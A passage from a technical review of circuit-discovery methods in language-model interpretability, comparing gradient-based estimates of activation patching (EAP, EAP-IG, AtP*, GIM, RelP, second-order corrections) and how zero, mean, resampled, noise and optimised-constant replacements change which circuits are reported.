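| Greater-Than | The earlier sentence about a war | EAP-IG was ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits |
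| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful and EAP was halfway there |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement partly because it missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges and had to be deleted, which left the circuits with 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. But on IOI, circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8, so both gradient methods still missed something.

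Hanna and colleagues found that more accurate estimates of patching effects only partly explain why EAP-IG works better than EAP. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects (above 0.8 on every task), but its average error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the exact ranking. It did better mainly on roughly the top 50 edges.

Zhang and Wang point out that EAP-IG estimates something other than the effect of a single patch, because blending the embeddings changes every node at once. In the earlier a × b example, both inputs fall from 2 to 0, and patching either one alone has an effect of −4. The gradient for a equals b, which averages 1 as both inputs fall together, so with enough steps EAP-IG gives each input a score of −2. The two scores add up to −4, the effect of replacing both inputs. A faithfulness test also replaces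 many edges at once, so this difference may help EAP-IG find faithful circuits even though it makes the scores worse estimates of the effects of single patches.

Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough in the tasks on which they varied the number. Averaging two gradients, one from the clean prompt and one from the corrupted prompt, did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. In the capped example, this shortcut gives −4.

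### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Some remedies target the operations that cause the error. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and its score for the first is 6 higher than for the second. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, gives the first token a weight of 0.998. If a corrupted query makes the scores equal, that weight falls to 0.5. The true change is about −0.50, but the slope at the clean point predicts −0.015.

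Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching missed many important queries and keys in Pythia models, apparently for this reason. Their solution is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it:

estimated effect = (patched weights − clean weights) · gradient of the metric with respect to the weights

In the example, the first factor is now correct. Recomputing the weights for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

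Kramár and colleagues also found errors when a node's direct effect and its effect through later nodes nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is −1.0 and the indirect effect is 0.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 25%, the two estimates cancel exactly and the node gets a score of 0.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer with the compensating node gives −1.0, so the average is no longer 0. This keeps the node on the list for an exact test, although the average isn't an accurate estimate of the total effect.

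In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that the ordinary method had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with indirect effects cancelling most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

Kramár and colleagues call the combination of both changes AtP\* and recommend it for a single pair of prompts. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many pairs, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. With many pairs, the softmax correction is still useful for attention, but Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

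They also developed a test for nodes that the estimates still miss. A researcher sets aside the highest-scoring nodes and patches random sets of the rest, then compares the average effect of the sets that include a given node with that of the sets that don't. With enough sets, this gives an upper limit on the effect of any missed node, at a chosen level of confidence. The test assumes that effects roughly add up, so it could miss redundant nodes.

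### Changing the backward pass

Attention can also hide an edge when no weight is close to 0 or 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider a head that splits its attention evenly between two tokens with identical value vectors. If a researcher lowers the score of one token, the softmax function moves its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for the score aⱼ shows why:

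∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum is over the other tokens, where s denotes the weights and gₖ is the gradient with respect to the weight on token k. If all the tokens with sizeable weights contribute equally, the differences are zero and the rest of the sum is tiny.

Exact patching of a single score gives almost the same answer, so the gradient estimates the patch fairly well here. The problem is redundancy, as in the earlier max(a, b) example. Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to the backward pass of EAP.

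The first is to recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2, which divides the scores by 2 and spreads the weights more evenly. If three tokens have scores of 4, 4 and 0, the weight of the third rises from 0.009 to 0.063. If the third token contributes something different from the other two, the gradients for those two are no longer close to zero.

GIM also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. In the earlier example, replacing a stream of (10, 0) with (−10, 0) changed the metric from 1 to −1, but the gradient estimate of the change was 0. With the scaling factor fixed at 1/10, the estimate is −20/10 = −2, which matches the actual change. The estimate would be less accurate if the two streams had different lengths.

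Finally, GIM halves the gradient at multiplications, such as query times key. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query of 4x and a key of 5x, with x = 3. The product is 180, so setting x to zero changes it by −180. The ordinary gradient estimate is −360, because it adds the full effect through the query to the full effect through the key. Halving it gives the correct value, −180. But an edge usually feeds only the query or only the key, and a node's output may affect one much more than the other. Edin and colleagues concede that dividing by 2 is too coarse in such cases.

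Redundant attention of this kind appeared in every input they examined, 65 to 1,200 times on average, depending on the model and dataset. They acknowledge that GIM assumes a patch changes all the interacting scores, which isn't always true. This probably explains why Zhang and Wang got mixed results when they compared GIM with patches of single heads. For the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In a separate comparison across the heads of Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM also does well on benchmarks of whole circuits, where replacing many edges at once makes joint effects more relevant.

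*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes more of the backward pass. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The table shows the rules for each operation.

| Operation | What RelP does |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treats the scaling factor as constant |
| Activation function in an MLP | Treats the ratio of output to input as constant |
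| Attention | Treats the attention weights as constant |
| Multiplication by a gate | Halves the gradient |

The activation rule helps with saturation because a function can be flat at a point and still have a sizeable output there. For the capped metric, the output is 6 and the input is 9, so the same idea gives a ratio of 2/3. Replacing B changes the input by −8, so the estimate is 2/3 × (−8) ≈ −5.3 instead of 0.

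RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did much better for the residual stream, where Nanda had found gradient estimates poor.

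The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. These experiments scored nodes, and the attention rule would cause a more serious problem for edges. An edge into a head's query or key can affect the output only by changing the attention weights, so if those weights are held constant, every such edge gets a score of zero. In the IOI circuit, this would remove the edges through which the S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend.

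### Estimating the curvature

Zhang and Wang take a more general approach and estimate the error itself. If δ is the change in the activation, y′ − y, then

exact effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives. It describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by δ on both sides gives one number, the curvature in the direction of the patch. For M = x², the second derivative is 2. Moving x from 3 to 1 gives a gradient estimate of −12, and the error term is ½ × 2 × (−2)² = 4. Adding the error term to the estimate gives −8, the exact effect.

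The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network after the patch. Zhang and Wang tried using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, which is easier to compute. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

To judge whether an estimate is trustworthy, they compare the error term with the estimate:

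reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |gradient estimate|)

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. In the x² example, the score is 4/12, or about 0.33. For the smaller change from 3 to 2.9, it is 0.01/0.6, or about 0.02. A score near 1 means that curvature could cancel the estimate or double it.

The correction needs only the product of H with δ, not the full matrix, which would be enormous. Two backward passes give this Hessian-vector product. The first finds the gradient g, and the second finds the gradient of g · δ. The correction is half the dot product of the result with δ. In Pythia-410M, computing it took 2.8 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

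If the change is large, the error left by the second-order estimate can also matter. Zhang and Wang then divide the change into K smaller steps, apply the second-order estimate at the start of each step and add up the results. In theory, the upper limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K, so five steps should reduce that limit by a factor of 25.

Most of the tests were on attention heads. The table shows each method's average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The version of integrated gradients in the last column changes one head's activation at a time, unlike EAP-IG.

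| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
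| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Not run |

One step usually helps, but in Pythia-410M it more than doubled the error on IOI. The change was so large that the curvature at the clean point poorly matched the curvature along the rest of the path, and the correction overshot. Using several steps fixed this.

A single step also fails in the capped example. The metric is flat around the clean point, so both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, and the corrected score for B is still 0. Five steps give −4.8, because three of them start below the cap. Zhang and Wang flag any component whose estimate is exactly zero, so B would at least get a warning, but so would A and C, whose estimates are correct. In the saturated attention example, one second-order step changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, still far from −0.50. Recomputing the softmax works much better there.

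These errors can change which heads a circuit includes. On IOI, head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (L4H11 in Zhang and Wang) ranks 7th by exact patching, with an effect of 0.765. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would leave it out. One second-order correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the first estimate as suspect. Across the top 20 heads, the correction increased agreement with exact patching from 95% to 100%, so the uncorrected ranking was already good apart from exceptions like this one.

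The large errors that remain on facts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Either the metric changes very abruptly along the path, or the error has a cause other than curvature, such as a mismatch in how the researchers computed the estimates and the exact effects.

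Integrated gradients for each head also take too much compute for larger models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a task takes about 25 days on one GPU. One second-order step took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. Part of this saving comes from handling all the heads in one calculation, which would normally include interactions between heads. The result may therefore differ slightly from the correction for a head patched alone.

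To save more compute, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components with high reliability scores. On IOI in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. The score tends to flag too many components rather than too few. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms.

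The error also depends on where the researcher patches. For MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 35.2% when they patched the input to the activation function and 4.3% when they patched its output. When they patched the output, the estimate didn't pass through that function. For the whole residual stream, the median error was 45.4%.

### Scores that change with the prompts

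Even a perfect estimate of an edge's effect on one pair of prompts may not predict its effect on another pair well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small separately for each IOI prompt. The effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, even within this one task. EAP and EAP-IG added estimation errors to this variation.

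Suppose one edge changes the metric by −2 on every prompt, while another changes it by −8 on a quarter of prompts and has no effect on the rest. Over many prompts, both average −2. In a sample of eight, however, the second edge's average could easily be −1 or −3. If the cutoff for the circuit is an absolute score of 1.5, the second edge will be included with some samples and left out with others. Averaging can also hide effects that differ in sign. An effect of 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest averages zero, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues average absolute values.

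To measure the consequences, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 edges have an index of 60/140, or about 0.43.

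They also reworded the prompts, varied the strength of the corruption, replaced the mean score with the median, and switched between EAP and versions of EAP-IG. The experiments covered IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Small changes in the data or settings often produced very different circuits. When they varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, no method was consistently more stable than the others.

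Unstable circuits can still be faithful. Bayat Makou and colleagues also got different edges from repeated searches, but the circuits mostly worked in each other's conditions. The instability is a bigger problem for claims about particular edges. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuit changes. An edge that appears in 95 of 100 circuits is much better supported than one that appears in 40.

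A more accurate estimate also does not determine which patch to estimate. With the capped metric, replacing A and B with their corrupted vectors has exact effects of 0 and −5 respectively, so B ranks first, but replacing them with zeros has exact effects of −2 and −1, so A ranks first. EAP-IG, AtP\*, GIM, RelP and the second-order correction all take the replacement value as given, so they cannot determine which ranking a researcher should use.

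## What zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacements remove

The table shows how much each of four replacements for one edge's vector lowers M on the clean prompt. It uses the original reader, M = 0.1 s₁ + 2 s₂, without the cap, so M starts at 9.

| Replacement | Vector put on edge B | Drop for A | Drop for B | Drop for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean over the two prompts | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
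| Value from either prompt, at random | (0, 2) or (0, −2) | 0 | 0 or 8, average 4 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt's value | (0, −2) | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Edge A has the same value on both prompts, so only replacing it with zero changes it. Edge B's two values are opposites, so their mean is zero, and replacing B with either zero or the mean removes the 4 it contributes. Replacing B with its corrupted value removes that 4 and subtracts another 4, because B then supports the wrong answer. Edge C adds nothing to M in any of these cases.

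### Zero

Zero ablation deletes everything on an edge, including whatever is the same on every prompt. It needs no second prompt or dataset. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used it for its main tests of whether circuits are necessary for their tasks and specific to them. But the paper calls zero an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model, and repeats the main tests using a mean over corrupted prompts instead of zero.

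Replacing an edge's value with zero can also add false information. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero may be a very unusual value for a node, in which case the downstream node receives a strong signal instead of none. Suppose an edge normally carries a value between 45 and 55, and the downstream node responds to how far that value falls below 50. A zero then produces a shortfall of 50, when the largest normal shortfall is 5.

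*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt later components that the task needs. The disruption can spread because every component writes to the same residual stream. In the paper's experiments, preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

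*InterpBench* (2024) provides a cleaner test with small transformers trained to implement known circuits. Ablating nodes outside the circuit had little or no effect when using mean or resample ablation, but significant effects when using zero ablation. The comparison somewhat favours resampling, because training swapped activations between inputs and never set them to zero.

Zero is a better choice if training has given it a meaning. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that a model trained with dropout learns to treat a zero as missing information. But dropout encourages components to duplicate each other's work, which makes behaviour harder to trace to a few of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to fill in hidden tokens. The model therefore has a learned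 representation of "no information at this position", and hiding a token puts it in a state it was trained on. This works for input tokens but not for the edges between heads, and it doesn't help with existing models that were trained without hidden tokens.

### Means over different sets of prompts

Mean ablation keeps the average vector and removes how each prompt differs from it. An average over IOI prompts probably still contains the information that a name comes next, because that is true of all of them, but an average over ordinary text doesn't. Suppose edge A averages (10, 0) on ordinary text. Replacing its vector with that average lowers M by 4, while using the average over the task's prompts leaves M unchanged.

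Wang and colleagues averaged activations over corrupted prompts when they tested their IOI circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) averaged over the pretraining data instead. They trained transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its mean. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it had 12 nodes and 9 edges.

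Another task shows why Gao and colleagues preferred the pretraining mean to patching between matched prompts. The model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but the name differs from pair to pair. Patching within a pair replaces the name with an identical one, so it misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the last token. The pretraining mean removes the name, so the circuit has to include the copying. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

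Li and Janson computed a separate mean at each token position from 20,000 prompts. But IOI prompts vary in length, and if only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation. Replacing the activation with this mean would preserve the information that the ablation should remove, so they pooled the later positions.

Replacing an edge's value with its mean gives the receiving component a sensible estimate of the missing value. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best possible constant if the rest of the model is linear and the loss is the squared error. Transformers aren't linear, so the mean can be a poor estimate. It may even be a value the edge never carries. For example, edge B is always (0, 2) or (0, −2), but its mean is (0, 0).

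### Resampling and unnatural states

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of neural networks, rejects both zero and mean ablation. Redwood argues that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activations contain no information relevant to the task, not that the rest of the model makes no use of it. The most direct test is to replace the activation with its value on another input, drawn at random. This resample ablation breaks the connection between the activation and the current prompt but keeps the activation's usual range and variation.

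Replacing an activation with zero or its mean can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Training hasn't shaped the model's behaviour there, so performance may fall for reasons unrelated to the task, or improve by chance. Both replacements also remove variation that later components may rely on.

Suppose a downstream component receives only edge B and outputs 2 × |s₂|. The output is 4 on both prompts, so it does not distinguish between them. Replacing s₂ with zero or its mean lowers the output to 0, which makes B look important. Replacing it with its value from either prompt leaves the output at 4.

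Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is a weaker test than resampling, which would be much harder for their circuits to pass. But they argue that putting the model in an unnatural state should hurt performance far more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation might make a good circuit look worse than it is but would rarely make a bad one look good. They also confirmed that the model could no longer do the tasks well when they ablated the circuits.

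A resampled value can also produce an unnatural state, because it may clash with the rest of the prompt. Li and Janson give the example of two sentences that both end just before a name, one about friends finding a bone and the other about two people having an argument. Their words don't line up, so an activation saved at a verb in one sentence may be inserted at a noun in the other. Resampling caused a fairly low loss on Greater-Than, where all prompts follow one template, and a fairly high loss on IOI, which has several templates.

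*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that enough swaps of entries between real activations will produce a point outside the region they fill, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1), both on the disc's boundary, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Patching an edge also combines values from different prompts, so the receiving component may get a sum that no real prompt would give it.

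Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution of activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, for example because it lies in a direction that the downstream component's weights map to zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs. A patch can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

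Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could identify patches that succeed only because of a pathway that is otherwise inactive. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters and made sure that the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. The distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one was little help in identifying the patches that depended on a planted pathway. On a task about gender pronouns, it did worse than chance in all four models. Showing that a replacement is close to natural activations therefore doesn't rule out that it succeeded only because of an otherwise inactive pathway.

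In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons being outside their normal range, though the test can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. When they trained an intervention in Qwen2.5-7B that couldn't use the directions that normally carry the information, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement relied on abnormal activity.

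### Matched prompts and random noise

Counterfactual ablation avoids many of these clashes because the other prompt matches the original almost word for word, so it removes only the information that differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if "Joe Biden" replaces "Angela Merkel" in a sentence about which country the person leads, patching misses the components that recognise a political leader. Counterfactual ablation also keeps information about token positions, which the prompts share, as Miller and colleagues also found for resampling between matched prompts. ACDC and EAP both normally use this kind of replacement.

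The false information that resampling adds depends on the corrupted prompt. If "Mary" and "John" trade places, the new activations support "John", as B's corrupted vector does in the table. Using a third name instead comes closer to just removing the information. Many behaviours have no closely matched corrupted prompt. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position.

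Researchers who can't build a matched prompt sometimes use Gaussian noise. In causal tracing, Meng and colleagues (2022) added noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name a sentence's subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". They then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. Noise deletes only part of the information, and it gives the model embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

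Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the results are highly sensitive to the amount of noise, and Redwood Research notes that noise may do nothing if the activations are much larger. Noise can also make an irrelevant edge look important. For example, the two entries of edge C cancel only because they are always in the ratio 20 to −1. Adding (1, 1) breaks this ratio and changes M by 2.1.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared noise with token swaps, such as changing "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with swaps. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps. On some arithmetic tasks,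 however, swaps gave the sharper peaks.

The two methods also found different heads on IOI in GPT-2 small. The researchers corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the results with probability as the metric.

| Type of head in the IOI circuit | Found with token swaps | Found with noise |
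|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Heads that detect the repeated name | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Heads that work against the right answer | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

With noise, head 0.10 also appeared to hurt performance, although earlier work found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, probably because it is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly.

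Noise also made the name movers behave abnormally. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names kept this pattern but reversed the names' roles. With noise, the name movers split their attention, putting 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs recovered about half of the lost logit difference after noise, compared with all of it after a swap. The researchers call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanism instead of just removing information. They recommend swaps whenever a suitable pair of prompts exists.

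A researcher using a swap must still choose which tokens to change. Corrupting the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the name movers, as the table shows. Corrupting the first mention of each name instead revealed all three with almost every combination of method and metric.

### Deletion, spoofing and the optimal constant

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information that the original value carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model behave as if it had received a different prompt, or can conflict with information from other components and produce a state unlike any in training.

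Suppose a classifier has to tell apart two equally common inputs and relies entirely on one component to do so. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each answer a probability of 50%, which makes its loss ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and its loss is infinite. The component produces that value naturally on the other input, so using natural activations does not prevent spoofing.

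To isolate deletion, Li and Janson look for the best performance that the model could achieve without the component's information. They replace the component with a constant:

a\* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(X, a), f(X))]

Optimal ablation fixes a component at the constant value a that minimises E[L(f(X), f(X, a))]. Here f(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, f(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L is the KL divergence between the two outputs, and E is the average over the task's prompts.

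The optimised constant, a\*, is the value of a that minimises g(a), the average loss when the component is fixed at a. No replacement that is independent of the prompt has a lower average loss. Zero and the mean are constants, so their losses can't be lower than g(a\*). If the replacement is random, its loss is the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. For instance, if resampling draws equally from three values with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its loss is 0.5, but always using the first value gives 0.2.

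Any additional loss from these methods must come from spoofing, because a\* contains no more information about the prompt than their replacement values do. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, since both start from the original prompt and can retain information about it.

The optimised replacement a\* has no formula, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent. They compared six replacements for each of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs on indirect object identification (IOI). One of the six, the counterfactual mean, is the mean over corrupted prompts.

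| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

Spoofing therefore accounts for about 89% of the median component's loss from zero ablation and 67% of its loss from mean ablation. Optimal ablation also comes closest to counterfactual ablation's ranking of components, without needing matched prompts. This is only indirect evidence that its ranking is right, because counterfactual ablation isn't a ground truth. The two methods also disagree more than the median suggests. Their average losses differ by a factor of eight, so some components must have a much larger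 loss under counterfactual ablation.

Li and Janson then used optimal constants to search for circuits, which ACDC and EAP can't easily do because the best constants change with every candidate circuit. Their method, uniform gradient sampling, learns the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. During training, it randomly mixes edges' original and replacement values, and it can adjust the constants at the same time. It also works with other replacements, and with counterfactual ablation it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest comparable circuit from ACDC.

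Small circuits accounted for much more of the model's behaviour when the replacements were optimal constants. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits had 32% lower loss with optimal constants than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling.

The circuits that researchers had found by hand also looked much closer to optimal for their size under optimal ablation than under the other replacements. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made one on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other replacements, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made ones had 84–85% less loss on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than.

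Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since researchers built these circuits from a detailed understanding of the model. On this view, the other replacements lower the scores of good circuits because of spoofing. The constants may instead compensate for what a circuit lacks. There is one trained vector for each node, or roughly 19,000 adjustable numbers in GPT-2 small. If these numbers help weak circuits more than strong ones, they will narrow the gap between them whether or not the hand-made circuits are good.

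The method also gave sharper results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing, but replaced the subject embeddings with an optimal constant instead of adding noise to them. The average probability of the right answer, normally 30.6%, fell to 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15–23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

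The high peak is partly a result of the training, which chooses the constant that makes restoring those layers work as well as possible. The training can't explain the low values in the middle layers, so they are better evidence that the constant removes some noise from the results.

A final experiment read a model's prediction from its middle layers by replacing the output of every later attention layer at the last token with a constant, while the later MLPs ran as usual. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 by about layer 35 of 48. The tuned lens, an earlier method that trains a linear map for each layer, never reached this level. By that layer, the last token's vector already contained nearly everything the model needed for its prediction.

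### Is the least harmful constant the right standard?

Optimal ablation measures how much the model needs the information an edge carries about the prompt, not how much it needs the edge itself. With squared error as the loss, the best constant for edge A is one that still adds 5 to M, so A scores 0. The massive activations in LLaMA2 would also score close to 0, although the model depends on them. Optimal ablation therefore suits a study of how the model distinguishes "Mary" from "John", but not a list of everything the model needs.

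The score also depends on how varied the prompts are. In the example with two inputs, suppose one of them makes up 90% of the data. If some constant makes the classifier give that input's answer a probability of 90%, the average loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.33. The component does the same job but looks less than half as important. This drop is reasonable for a measure of information, because the component has less uncertainty to resolve. But the dependence on prompt variety makes scores from different datasets hard to compare, and in an unbalanced dataset the constant can supply the most common answer by itself.

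Optimising the constant might also bring in mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk, but think it unlikely that a model would have many spare mechanisms for a complex task. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention to change the model's answer on the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes relied mostly on the pathways they had planted, provided those pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range. These figures don't transfer directly to optimal ablation, because the pathways were planted and the intervention had a different goal, but they do show that an optimiser will use a hidden route if one is available.

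Li and Janson also concede that some spoofing may remain. If an edge always carries strong and exact information, there may be no value that the model would treat as "unknown", so even the best constant gives it false information. The lowest possible loss is then still higher than the loss from deletion alone.

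## How the replacement value changes the reported circuit

The effect of the replacement value is easiest to see in a model whose algorithm researchers already know. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, without any training. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of x's so far. For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

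One edge in this model runs from the input embedding to the attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every string, so patching in the edge's vector from another string changes nothing the model uses. Replacing the vector with zeros deletes the positions. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

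This explains why three search methods did poorly in an earlier test. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, a method that trains a mask to switch off as many parts as possible, and a method that estimates effects from gradients. They used the same model and another that reverses a sequence. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the reference circuit listed the edges that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly. They had also changed the mask and gradient methods to score edges instead of nodes, which probably helped those two, but ACDC already worked on edges.

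Edge A in the three-edge example is similar because it carries the same vector on both prompts. If a search keeps every edge whose replacement lowers M by more than 1, it reports A and B when edges are replaced with zeros, but only B when they are replaced with means or corrupted values. The table gives the faithfulness of both circuits under each replacement.

| Replacement outside the circuit | M with nothing kept | M with B kept | Faithfulness of B alone | Faithfulness of A and B |
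|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Mean over the two prompts | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt's value | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with only B is either perfect or less than half right, although the model and the prompt are the same in every row.

### The published IOI circuit under other tests

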